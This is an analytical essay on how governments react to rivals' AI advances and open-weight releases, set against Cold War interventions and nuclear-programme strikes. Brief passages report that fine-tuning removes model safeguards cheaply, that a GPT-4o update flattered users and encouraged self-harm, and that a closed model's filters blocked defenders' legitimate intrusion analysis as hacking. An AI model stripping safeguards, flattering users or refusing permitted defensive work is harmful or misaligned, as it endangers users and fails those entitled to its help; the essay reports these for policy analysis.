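# How powerful states respond to rivals' AI successes and open-weight releases

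## The question and the terms it needs

When a foreign company or state achieves something in artificial intelligence (AI), governments may ignore it, fund their own version, ban the foreign version from government offices, or try to cut off its developer's supply of chips. What determines their reaction is an open question. One proposed answer is that governments react more harshly when others could easily copy the success.

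On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed the two most powerful American models, and promised to release the full model for download by 27 July. Four days after the launch, parts of the Trump administration were again pushing for limits on Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Others in the administration had blocked several such plans in 2025. On 23 July a British and an American government institute published a joint test that found K3 much worse at hacking than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

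So officials in Washington were discussing limits on K3 even though its own maker did not call it the best model, government testers found it comparatively weak at hacking, and the public could not yet download it. Perhaps they were worried that the public soon would be able to. But K3 was also Chinese and cheap enough to take customers from American companies, and either fact could explain the reaction about as well.

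### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines and sells access to the answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asks for nothing more than that. Newspapers often write "open source" instead, which is usually too generous. Most such releases leave out the training data and the training process, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note, so an outsider can run and alter the model but cannot retrace how it came about. (Two organisations wrote that framework together: Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models and so has a stake in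 the matter.)

For a regulator the important change is that the user stops depending on the provider, a point that Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, puts at the centre of the problem. Someone who has downloaded the weights can:

- run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can neither watch the use nor cut it off;
- switch off the filters that block harmful requests, since these sit outside the model;
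- fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, to add skills or to remove its refusals;
- pass the altered copy on to others.

Fine-tuning can strip out a model's safeguards with a few dozen examples in a few minutes, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding that Gomes cites. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of text models altered for this purpose already circulate. Closed models are vulnerable too, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. In an experiment that Gomes describes, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the safety training of an OpenAI model. With a closed model, however, the company can still shut down the fine-tuning service.

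The same freedom helps defenders. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's systems. Its staff first turned to a closed American model, but the model's safeguards blocked their questions as attempted hacking. They then analysed the intrusion with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which they ran on their own servers.

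Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work. Similarly, a government that orders websites to remove a model's files can make the model harder to find, which is of some use, but it cannot recall existing copies.

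But not everyone who can download a model can use it. Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised. They come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more specialised chips. Because the largest open models need so much hardware, Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Many smaller models run on ordinary computers. How easily a success can spread is therefore a matter of degree, which the label "open" indicates only roughly.

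### What counts as a safety-relevant success

A safety-relevant success is an AI result that changes what harm AI can do or how well people can control it. It takes three forms, and governments have reason to view each differently.

The most obvious form is a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon.

A method that makes AI safer also counts. For example, developers can remove texts on dangerous biology from the training data, so that a model never learns the material and people who download it have less to recover. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has greatly reduced what some models know about the subject, and that one team did it with less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Another team tried a version on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, so the method is promising but unproven. Most governments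 should want others to copy a method like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats the safety of open-weight models as an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders.

The remaining form is proof that a developer can build a capable model cheaply or release one openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American limits on chip exports, supplied such proof in January 2025 with its open-weight model R1. Gomes reports the claim that R1 rivaled the leading closed systems at a fraction of their cost. Even people who never downloaded the model learned from this claim what to attempt.

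The three forms spread in different ways. A capability can be passed on as a file, a safety method has to be built into a training run by a willing developer, and a proof can spread through news reports alone. Some of a closed model's capability can also spread through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, so keeping weights private slows copying but doesn't rule it out. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denied.

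### Kinds of response and how to rank them

A government can imitate a foreign success by funding or encouraging something similar at home. It can also adopt a protective restriction, which limits use of the foreign product within its own offices or market. China, for instance, screens every model, foreign or domestic, before a developer may offer it to the Chinese public. Denial extends beyond the government's own market and withholds inputs such as chips, computing power or finance to make the success slower or more expensive to repeat. Coercion means imposing or threatening harm to make the other side stop or change what it does.

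Denial and coercion are easy to confuse, and one measure often serves both purposes. They differ in whether success depends on the target's decision. A chip embargo can slow a laboratory whatever its managers decide, whereas a threat works only if they give in. Thorbecke recounts in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese firms of theft by distillation and said that sanctions were "on the table". This was a threat, and if he meant to change the firms' conduct, it was attempted coercion.

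Comparing cases across decades also requires a measure of severity. The scale below is this reference's own, and no government or research body uses it.

- 0, no measure. The White House's AI framework of summer 2026 took a hands-off approach to open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).
- 1, warning or domestic investment. After weeks of debate over sanctions, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, as The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports from the New York Times.
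- 2, ban on government use. Officials floated a ban on Chinese models in American government systems, one of the options that Just Security lists.
- 3, limits on private use. In 2025 the White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. It dropped the idea, Axios reported.
- 4, denial of inputs. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting, through data centres in other countries, computing power that they may not import. BIS (2026) speaks of "super intelligence" chips, a label in some American documents of that period for what everyone else calls AI chips.
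- 5, sabotage or force. An older technology supplies the example: Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981.

The examples for steps 2 and 3 are proposals, included to show how severe a measure at each step would be. A proposal or threat does not itself count as reaching a step. The steps are numbered in order of severity but are not evenly spaced, since the gap between 4 and 5 is plainly larger than the gap between 1 and 2. The numbering does not account for motive, because a ban on government use may reflect honest caution or a wish to favour domestic firms.

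A measure's step depends on what it would stop in practice, which makes some measures hard to place. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to which American exports need a licence, so putting a Chinese laboratory on it looks like step 4. Yet the officials who discussed doing so in 2025 and 2026 seem to have wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese models, which is step 3. Just Security calls this use of an export control on imports a "puzzling idea".

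### The spread hypothesis and its four rivals

The spread hypothesis is the claim that, other things equal, powerful states react more strongly to successes that others could copy. It is hard to hold other things equal. K3 was Chinese, capable, cheap and about to be downloadable, so a harsh reaction to it fits almost any explanation and doesn't help us choose between them.

Comparing pairs of successes that are alike in origin, ability and price, but where one is much easier for others to copy, could settle whether the hypothesis is right. If it is, governments should usually respond to the more copyable one with a higher step on the scale. If they treat the two alike, or respond more harshly to the closed one, the hypothesis is wrong. Timing gives a weaker check. The talk of limits on K3 began a week before the weights were out, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Moonshot had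 already announced the date. The same talk about a model that nobody planned to publish would count against it.

Safety methods are also a useful test. They are as easy to copy as anything in AI, so if they draw no hostile reaction, ease of copying alone does not provoke one. At most, easy copying could then worsen a government's reaction to successes it already dislikes. This narrower claim seems more plausible, but it is harder to test because one must first establish what the government disliked.

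Four other explanations compete with the hypothesis.

One explanation is that states react to the power of the rival behind the success. If so, they should treat a closed Chinese model as good as K3 the same way, and react little to an equally good open model from a French company. Much of the commentary on K3 takes this view. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* said that the model narrowed the American lead, and the Chinese experts in Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, saw American fear of losing technological dominance. But Zhang writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and Beijing would like readers to see that motive. Better evidence comes from Axios, which reported that the White House wanted to preserve open AI development while taking a hard line on China. American weights are as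 easy to copy as Chinese ones, so a government worried about copying itself should have worried about both. However, a model's spread can also be a source of power. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that each foreign company that builds on a Chinese model may add to Beijing's influence. A state could then fear spread because of who gains from it, and the two explanations would partly overlap.

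Governments may instead react to direct danger, meaning the harm that tests show a model can do. Reactions should then rise and fall with test results, at home as well as abroad, and a model that scores poorly should be left alone however many people download it. The joint British and American test is weaker evidence against this explanation than it appears. Threats of sanctions came in the same week as the mediocre result, but the stronger models in the comparison sat behind their makers' filters, and a weaker model without filters may do more harm in practice. Tse and colleagues argue for this reason that developers should set stricter danger thresholds for models they intend to publish. To tell the explanations apart, one has to ask how governments react when capability changes but openness does not, and vice versa.

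If commercial loss drives the response, the pattern should be different. Governments should act when a foreign product, open or closed, takes sales from domestic firms with political influence, and lose interest when no such firm suffers. Companies should also split according to their commercial interests. They reportedly did, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pressed for restrictions, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta resisted, and the administration backed off for the time being. But the split is not quite so clean, because OpenAI later joined an industry letter against restricting open-weight models, according to Just Security. The lobbying also doesn't show that officials acted, or held back, because of what the companies wanted.

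The last rival hypothesis, which may be underrated, is that states act where they can enforce something. If so, they would put their heaviest measures on things that a few parties control, such as chips, cloud contracts and their own purchasing, and do little about files that anyone can copy. This is almost the opposite of what the spread hypothesis predicts, because the easier a success is to copy, the less useful it is to ban it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described an outright American ban on downloadable models as nearly impossible to enforce.

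By mid-November no such ban existed, although Chinese developers still feared one, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The new BIS rule, by contrast, was detailed and targeted a bottleneck. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, and for certain chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule fits the enforcement explanation well. But it is weak evidence about K3, because it closes a gap in controls that date from October 2022 and would have made sense to its drafters even if Moonshot had never published anything.

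## The claim that small, copyable successes are punished hardest

The spread hypothesis is much older than the dispute over AI models. During the Cold War, the United States repeatedly acted against small left-wing governments that could not plausibly have hurt it. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1992), a critic of the Cold War, offered a bolder version of the hypothesis in *The Threat of a Good Example*. He argued that Washington feared these governments might succeed, because other countries would then copy them, and that the weakest countries worried Washington most.

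### How the argument works

Chomsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. American planners want a world economy that serves American investors, and they cannot let pieces of it drift away.
2. Most of the small countries they attack are worth little in themselves. Grenada had about a hundred thousand people and some nutmeg. American business would not have noticed if Nicaragua had disappeared.
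3. If such a country improves its people's lives on its own terms, people elsewhere will ask why they can't do the same.
4. The poorer the country, the more persuasive its example. If Grenada can manage it with almost nothing, a country with more resources has less reason to hold back.
5. Washington therefore destroys the experiment before others copy it, and tells the public that it is stopping the Soviet Union.

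Step 3 is a version of the spread hypothesis. Step 4 goes further and seems to be the weakest part of the argument. A tiny country's success may impress people but teach them little, since an industrial country has few problems in common with a small island that grows nutmeg. Weak countries are also easier to attack, so planners who were equally annoyed by a strong country and a weak one would be more likely to invade the weak one. A list of small victims therefore doesn't show whether Washington feared them most or found them easiest to beat. To show that it feared them most, we need evidence that officials saw smallness itself as a reason to worry.

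Chomsky's own cases don't fit step 4 especially well. Chile and Indochina are two of the places where he thinks the fear of imitation was clearest, but he describes Chile as fairly big and Indochina as pretty big.

### What officials wrote about Chile and Guatemala

The best evidence for the argument comes from Chile, where Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the presidential election of September 1970. Chomsky says that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, called Chile a "virus" that would infect the region, with effects as far away as Italy. Chomsky gives no source for the word, but Kissinger made nearly the same point in a secret memorandum to Nixon of 5 November 1970, published by the National Security Archive (2020), a research group that collects declassified documents. He warned that Allende's "model effect can be insidious". He wrote that a successful elected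 Marxist government would set a precedent for other countries, "especially in Italy", and that its "imitative spread" would alter the world balance.

Nixon evidently agreed. The next day he told the National Security Council that his main concern was that Allende would consolidate power and "the picture projected to the world will be his success". A few days later he told Kissinger by phone that if Allende could make a Marxist, anti-American policy work, others would do the same.

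These private remarks matched the orders that followed. A directive issued that week told officials to block international loans to Chile, end American export credits, encourage American companies to leave, and look for ways to push down the price of copper, Chile's main export. It also authorised the CIA to draw up its own plans. On the response scale, the directive combines denial of inputs (step 4) with plans for sabotage (step 5). The CIA had tried and failed to start a military coup before Allende took office. In September 1973 the Chilean army overthrew him.

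In *Kissinger and Chile*, the historian Peter Kornbluh (2023) notes that Kissinger expected Allende to look moderate and independent of Moscow, rather like Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito. Kissinger thought this made Allende more dangerous, because a moderate, lawfully elected Marxist would be easier for others to imitate. Kornbluh reads US policy as an attempt to turn Chile into a model of failure. That aim is hard to explain if the planners cared only about what Chile itself could do to the United States.

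Chomsky quotes a State Department official who called Guatemala's land reform "a powerful propaganda weapon" with a strong appeal to peasants in Honduras and El Salvador. The quotation is genuine. Stephen Streeter, who reviewed decades of scholarship for History Cooperative, dates it to late 1953 and traces it to *Shattered Hope* (1991) by the historian Piero Gleijeses. Fandom's wiki page *1954 Guatemalan coup d'état*, a weak source, identifies the official as Charles R. Burrows. By late 1953, President Jacobo Arbenz was redistributing land, including some owned by the United Fruit Company, an American banana firm. In June 1954 a small CIA-backed exile army invaded, the Guatemalan army declined to fight for Arbenz, and he resigned.

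Streeter concludes that American officials thought Guatemala's revolution far more likely to spread by example than by force. But they also had other worries about the neighbours. George Gedda, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2004), says that Arbenz's government had allied itself with the Caribbean Legion, a group opposed to right-wing dictatorships in Nicaragua, Venezuela and the Dominican Republic. A government that helps to overthrow its neighbours gives them a more ordinary reason for alarm than the example it sets. American intelligence analysts were also worried about Guatemala itself. In a May 1953 estimate quoted by Streeter, they predicted that land reform would let communists organise a peasantry that had so far been politically inactive.

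### Laos and Grenada

Chomsky infers that the United States feared Laos and Grenada would set a good example, since it used so much force against countries that mattered so little. He quotes no official who expressed that fear about either country.

Chomsky says that the bombing of Laos wiped out large settled areas and that, as officials conceded, it had nothing to do with the war in South Vietnam. That is too simple for the air war as a whole. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume XXVIII, Laos*, the State Department's official collection of documents, connects the start of the air war to infiltration through the Laotian panhandle, the strip of territory through which North Vietnam moved soldiers and supplies into the South. Chomsky's description better suits the bombing of northern Laos. Even there, the volume presents American action in early 1964 as a response to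 offensives by North Vietnam and the Pathet Lao, the Laotian communist movement. Its headings give the official view and don't settle why Washington cared, but they do show that more was happening in Laos than what Chomsky calls a "very low-level social revolution".

In October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a hostile Grenada could interrupt oil shipments to Western Europe during a Soviet attack, an explanation Chomsky mocks. It does sound far-fetched, but a paper in the Reagan Library's files (2023) makes a somewhat better case. Its writer calls Cuba the most important outside player in Grenada's "experiment with Leninism" and links the island to a wider worry about Soviet bases and Cuban-sponsored revolts.

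The timing of the invasion fits poorly with Chomsky's claim. Grenada's popular leader, Maurice Bishop, came to power in 1979, and the United States invaded six days after a rival faction of his own movement killed him. By then the revolution was no longer an example others would want to copy. Fear of imitation may have contributed to American hostility, which had begun years earlier, but it is a poor explanation for why the United States invaded that week.

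### The domino theory

American governments also had a public theory of how communism spreads. At a news conference on 7 April 1954, transcribed by the American Presidency Project, President Eisenhower gave three reasons why Indochina mattered. It produced materials the world needed, its people might come under a dictatorship, and its fall to communism might cause other countries to fall in turn, which he called the "falling domino" principle.

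Chomsky argues that the domino theory was the version "for public consumption" of what planners privately called the rotten apple theory, after the apple that spoils the barrel. In both theories, events in a minor country matter because of what happens next elsewhere, but the theories differ on how change spreads. In the domino theory, a country can fall because a neighbour invades it, arms its rebels or frightens its government into giving up. In the rotten apple theory, a good example spreads only if people abroad like what they see and choose to copy it. A communist state that became poorer and more brutal could still bring down its neighbours by force or intimidation, but few people abroad would want to copy it.

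So the test is whether officials worried about success itself. Nixon and Kissinger plainly did in Chile. Kissinger's argument combined the two theories, with countries falling one after another, each through an election. The evidence for voluntary imitation is thinner in Southeast Asia. Chomsky says the real fear was that Thailand, Malaya and Indonesia would emulate an independent Indochina, but he cites no document for it.

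At least some US officials doubted the domino theory. In June 1964 President Johnson asked whether the rest of Southeast Asia would necessarily follow if Laos and South Vietnam came under North Vietnamese control. The CIA replied in *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"* (1964) that only Cambodia was likely to fall, according to JFK+50's blog post *LBJ Asks, Will All SE Asia Fall If Laos & South Vietnam Fall?* (2016). In 1975 communists took power in South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, but not in Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia.

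Johnson escalated the war anyway. He may not have believed the analysts, or he may have had reasons that did not depend on dominoes.

### Was the real fear Soviet power?

The obvious objection to Chomsky is that these governments were aligned with the Soviet Union or soon would be. Officials had some grounds for thinking so about Guatemala. The CIA's *Present Political Situation in Guatemala and Possible Developments During 1952* (1952) reported that communists there had political influence far beyond their numbers. Hirsch's *Memorandum for the Record* (1953), on the debriefing of the American ambassador, recorded that they held key positions in the land reform movement, the unions and the administration below cabinet level. Later research partly supports this view. Gleijeses interviewed Arbenz's widow and former party leaders, and established that Arbenz sympathised with communist ideas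 and had enacted the land reform because of them.

But the communists' influence in Guatemala City did not mean that Moscow controlled them. The State Department's *Effect Upon Guatemala of Arms Procurement by El Salvador, Honduras, and Nicaragua* (1953) cites an intelligence estimate that the party had at most 1,000 members. According to Streeter, Guatemalan communists begged for Soviet advice and help, but Moscow was not interested. A shipment of weapons from Czechoslovakia, discovered in May 1954, looked at the time like proof of Soviet involvement. Gedda reports that the State Department later found no link between the dealer and the Czech government, and that the arms were left over from the Nazi era. The CIA operation was already under way when the shipment was discovered.

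The Soviet explanation fits Chile less well. A government study completed before the confrontation, which Kornbluh quotes, found that the United States had "no vital national interests" there and that Allende would not significantly change the military balance. It did foresee a psychological setback for the United States and an advance for "the Marxist idea". These findings are close to what Chomsky would predict. But the Soviet Union was still relevant, because if other countries had imitated Allende, some might have left the Western alliance. Kissinger's mention of the world balance suggests he had this in mind. Fear of Chile's example and fear of Soviet gains may have been parts of the same worry.

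Chomsky also replies more generally that if the Soviet threat had driven American policy, the policy should have changed when the threat vanished. Chomsky (2014), in *America's Real Foreign Policy*, says that after 1989 everything continued "much as before". This shows at most that Washington would intervene without a Soviet threat, not that its motive was fear of a good example. In December 1989, for instance, the United States invaded Panama to remove Manuel Noriega, a military ruler accused of drug trafficking whose government few people saw as a model.

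### Was it credibility?

A great power may also punish a small one to protect its credibility, by showing that nobody can defy it without serious consequences. It wants to stop others from copying the defiance, whether or not the defiant government does its people any good.

In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1970), which records the council meeting on Chile, Nixon complains that it has become fashionable to kick the United States around, and says it must sometimes react to show it won't stand for this. He worries that if Chile gets away with its policy, undecided Latin American leaders will take courage. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, an excerpt from a 1964 American policy paper, describes the war there as a test case of whether the United States could help a country defeat a communist insurgency. In *Rogue States*, Chomsky himself quotes the former secretary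 of state Dean Acheson, who in 1963 defended action against Cuba as a response to a challenge to American "power, position, and prestige".

In Chile, concern for credibility is hard to separate from fear of a good example. When Nixon spoke of Allende's success, he could have meant better schools and wages or survival in office after defying Washington, and he probably meant some of both. Credibility better explains the invasion of Grenada in October 1983, because a government that had just killed its own leader was unlikely to be a model for others but could still embarrass the United States by surviving.

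Another of Nixon's remarks supports the enforcement explanation instead, and nearly states it outright. He said that Chile was not like Europe, where the United States had to get along with Tito and with Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu because "no change is possible", whereas Latin America was "not gone". He tolerated independent communists where he could do nothing about them and opposed a Marxist where he could act. This explanation accounts for the harsh treatment of small nearby countries without assuming that their smallness made them especially feared.

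### Was it business?

Critics of the Guatemalan coup long blamed United Fruit. The company stood to lose land, and Gedda notes that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, both owned its stock. Guatemala offered about $600,000 in compensation, based on the low values the company had declared for tax purposes. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer treated the company's lobbying as decisive.

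Historians who later used the archives mostly disagree. Streeter finds the claim that United Fruit masterminded the coup untenable, partly because the declassified record shows so little trace of the company's influence. It was the CIA that drew the State Department's attention to Guatemala, and soon after the coup the administration let a long-delayed antitrust suit against the company go ahead. José Manuel Fortuny, a former leader of the Guatemalan communists, said that the Americans "would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas".

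In Chile too, companies had a great deal to lose. In *Kissinger and Chile*, an earlier document collection, Kornbluh (2013) notes that Kissinger told Nixon a billion dollars of American investment was at stake. The telephone company ITT worked with the CIA to keep Allende from office. After more documents had appeared, Kornbluh judged that the White House listened to the companies but did not put their interests first.

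Chomsky can accept all this because his claim is about American investors as a group, and he expects planners to act even where no particular company cares. But almost any evidence then fits his claim, since he could take strong lobbying as a sign that investors were in charge and weak lobbying as a sign that planners were looking after the whole class. That makes his explanation of a coup much harder to test than one that blames a single company, such as United Fruit.

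### Which cases are missing?

Chomsky picked countries that the United States attacked. To know whether small, attractive experiments provoke punishment, we also need to look at the ones it left alone.

Bolivia is the obvious counterexample. After a revolution in 1952, its government nationalised the largest tin mines and broke up big estates. Bolivia was poor, and its reforms were at least as radical as Guatemala's and as easy to copy, yet the Eisenhower administration gave it aid. Costa Rica nationalised its banks, abolished its army and built a welfare state without provoking an American-backed coup. A defender of Chomsky could answer that aid let Washington tame the Bolivian revolution, and that Costa Rica's leaders were firmly anticommunist. Both answers are reasonable, but both imply that something besides ease of copying decided who was punished.

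The economist Scott Sumner raised a related doubt in a post on Econlib. He pointed out that American governments disliked many leaders whom they failed to remove, including Fidel Castro, and that the Chilean army might have overthrown Allende without American encouragement. This is a good objection to the belief that the United States decides who governs everywhere, but it barely weakens Chomsky's account of motive, because a government can want something and fail to get it, or get it by luck.

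Kissinger's memorandum is advocacy as well as evidence, and he may have made the danger of imitation sound worse than he thought it was. In September 1970 his aide Viron Vaky told him it was hard to argue that Allende was a mortal threat to the United States, Kornbluh reports. The State Department preferred to live with Allende and support his opponents in the 1976 election. Kissinger had the council meeting postponed by a day so that he could win Nixon over first. Even so, he presumably chose the argument because he expected it to work on Nixon, and it did.

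### What the quantitative studies test

Counting many cases can help with the selection problem. None of the five studies below tests whether weaker countries are punished more harshly, so they provide no statistical support for step 4 of Chomsky's argument, but they are relevant to other parts of it.

Barbara Walter's *Building Reputation* (2006) comes closest to testing whether fear of spread shapes how governments respond. She asked why governments fight some separatists and make concessions to others. She proposed that a government with many restless regions is less willing to give way than a government with only one, because it must worry that each concession will invite the next demand. Using data on self-determination movements worldwide from 1940 to 2000, she found that governments were less likely to accommodate a movement when the country contained more ethnic groups that might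 make demands later and when the land those groups might claim was more valuable.

The spread hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which governments respond more harshly when there are more potential imitators. But Walter measured how many groups might follow, and inferred governments' fear of imitation from what they did. The governments she studied were also protecting their own territory, where they have far more at stake than in a foreign country's land reform. And they wanted to suppress the lesson that pressure works, so her result supports the credibility explanation at least as much as Chomsky's.

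Earlier research had found that civil war nearby makes rebellion at home more likely. Nathan Danneman and Emily Ritter expected rulers to know this and to crack down before rebellion spread to their own countries. In *Contagious Rebellion and Preemptive Repression* (2014), they compared each government's human rights violations with the amount of civil war around it, counting closer conflicts more heavily and allowing for lasting differences between countries. Abuses rose as civil war became more common nearby.

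That is decent evidence that governments react to the prospect of contagion. But some of the danger would have been physical, because wars send weapons, fighters and refugees across borders as well as ideas. The governments in this study also acted against their own citizens and left the source of the contagion alone. On the response scale, this is much closer to a protective restriction than to an attack on the country that set the example.

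*The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009), by Peter Leeson and Andrea Dean, examines the separate question of whether examples actually spread. Leeson and Dean studied more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000 and estimated how changes in democracy passed between neighbours. They found that changes did spread, but only weakly, with a country taking on about 11% of the average change in democracy among its neighbours.

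This effect is small. Suppose a country has four neighbours and one of them gains ten points on a scale of democracy while the other three stay the same. The neighbours' average gain is 2.5 points, and the country would gain 11% of that, or less than 0.3 points. This estimate measures actual spread, not what governments feared, and socialist land reform may spread differently from democracy. An average can also hide rare cascades like the one in Eastern Europe in 1989, which a cautious planner might worry about. Still, if political examples are usually this weak, the chain from Santiago to Rome that Kissinger feared was unlikely.

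Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) examines why the United States tried to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She identified 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. Her list is much less selective than Chomsky's because it includes failures, which made up more than half of the covert attempts. She sorted the motives into three kinds: weakening an existing rival or its alliance, preventing a state from becoming a threat later, and keeping control of a region. She argues that security interests explain the attempts better than business interests or the wish to promote democracy.

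This counts against the investor-centred part of Chomsky's argument. It is weaker evidence about fear of spread, because O'Rourke did not isolate that motive. Kissinger's worry about Italy could count as preventing a future threat, and Nixon's insistence on keeping Latin America falls under regional control.

Daniel Berger, William Easterly, Nathan Nunn and Shanker Satyanath revived the commercial explanation in *Commercial Imperialism?* (2013). They used declassified records to identify when the CIA had installed or propped up foreign leaders between 1947 and 1989, then compared those countries' trade with and without American influence. After interventions, the countries' imports from the United States rose sharply, but their exports to it did not change. The extra imports were concentrated in industries where American producers were relatively uncompetitive, and the evidence suggested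 that the foreign governments themselves were the buyers. So these governments seem to have bought American goods for political reasons.

The study measures trade after the interventions, not whether Washington feared that a success would spread or whether any did. Washington may have intervened to gain these sales, or a leader who owed his job to the CIA may have found it wise to buy American. Still, the finding makes it harder to dismiss commercial motives just because United Fruit did not control policy in Guatemala.

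## Attacks and sanctions against nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are easier to learn from than the Cold War interventions. Only around thirty countries have ever explored building a bomb, and historians know who most of them were, so researchers can compare the programmes that other states attacked with the ones they tolerated. That comparison is harder for the Cold War interventions because nobody has a full list of the small left-wing experiments that Washington left alone. Nuclear programmes also resemble AI models more closely than land reforms do, because they are technical successes that others might copy.

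### Which programmes came under attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps built a data set of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They looked for what distinguished these pairs of countries from pairs in which neither state considered an attack.

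There were few attacks. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941, and most of them belong to wars that had already begun:

- British commandos, Allied bombers and saboteurs went after the heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, and the ferry carrying its output, between 1942 and 1944.
- Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and did little damage. From 1984 Iraq repeatedly raided Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr.
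- The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991, then struck again in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998.
- Israel destroyed Osirak in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, after the period that the 2010 study covers. Fuhrmann calls these raids "bolt from the blue" attacks, since no war was going on.

States have also considered attacks that they didn't carry out. Kennedy looked at using Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons against China's programme in the early 1960s. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant and didn't get it. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The United States considered using force against North Korea in 1994 before the two governments reached a deal.

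Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a country was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the country building the bomb was highly authoritarian, and when the two governments' foreign policies diverged. In one of their models, the coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The coefficient is on the model's own scale and is not a multiple of the risk. It is nearly three times its standard error, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Fox and colleagues re-ran the calculation in 2020 and got the same number, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that Fuhrmann and Kreps coded each case sensibly.

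In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Some individual cases, several of which Fuhrmann himself describes, seem to contradict this. Washington held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indian officials feared international condemnation. George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Perhaps these risks stop some governments from carrying out an attack but not from considering one. The data set combines considered and actual attacks for some purposes, and with so few attacks a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

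The finding about violent conflict also has a simple explanation, which is that countries already bombing each other's factories will sometimes bomb a reactor too. Fuhrmann says that Iraq's raids on Bushehr were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. The remaining evidence on how states respond to a rival's technical success in peacetime is the two Israeli raids, the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, and the attacks that governments planned but dropped.

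This evidence doesn't test the spread hypothesis directly, because Fuhrmann and Kreps didn't measure whether attackers feared imitation, but it does support the explanation that states react to the rival behind the success. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and had poor relations with Israel, but the two countries had not fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. Fuhrmann also points out that an American attack on Britain's programme in the early 1950s was unthinkable.

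### Why a state might strike early

A strong state that sees a rival building a bomb can act now, while the rival is still weak, or wait and perhaps face a nuclear-armed rival later. Political scientists call an attack made for this reason preventive war. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *c*, the cost of striking now, including any retaliation;
- *p*, the chance that the rival gets the bomb if nobody stops it;
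- *q*, the chance that it gets the bomb despite a strike;
- *L*, the loss the strong state expects if the rival succeeds.

The expected loss is *p* × *L* from waiting and *c* + *q* × *L* from striking. Striking therefore has the smaller expected loss when *c* is less than (*p* − *q*) × *L*, the loss the strike is expected to prevent. The numbers below are invented.

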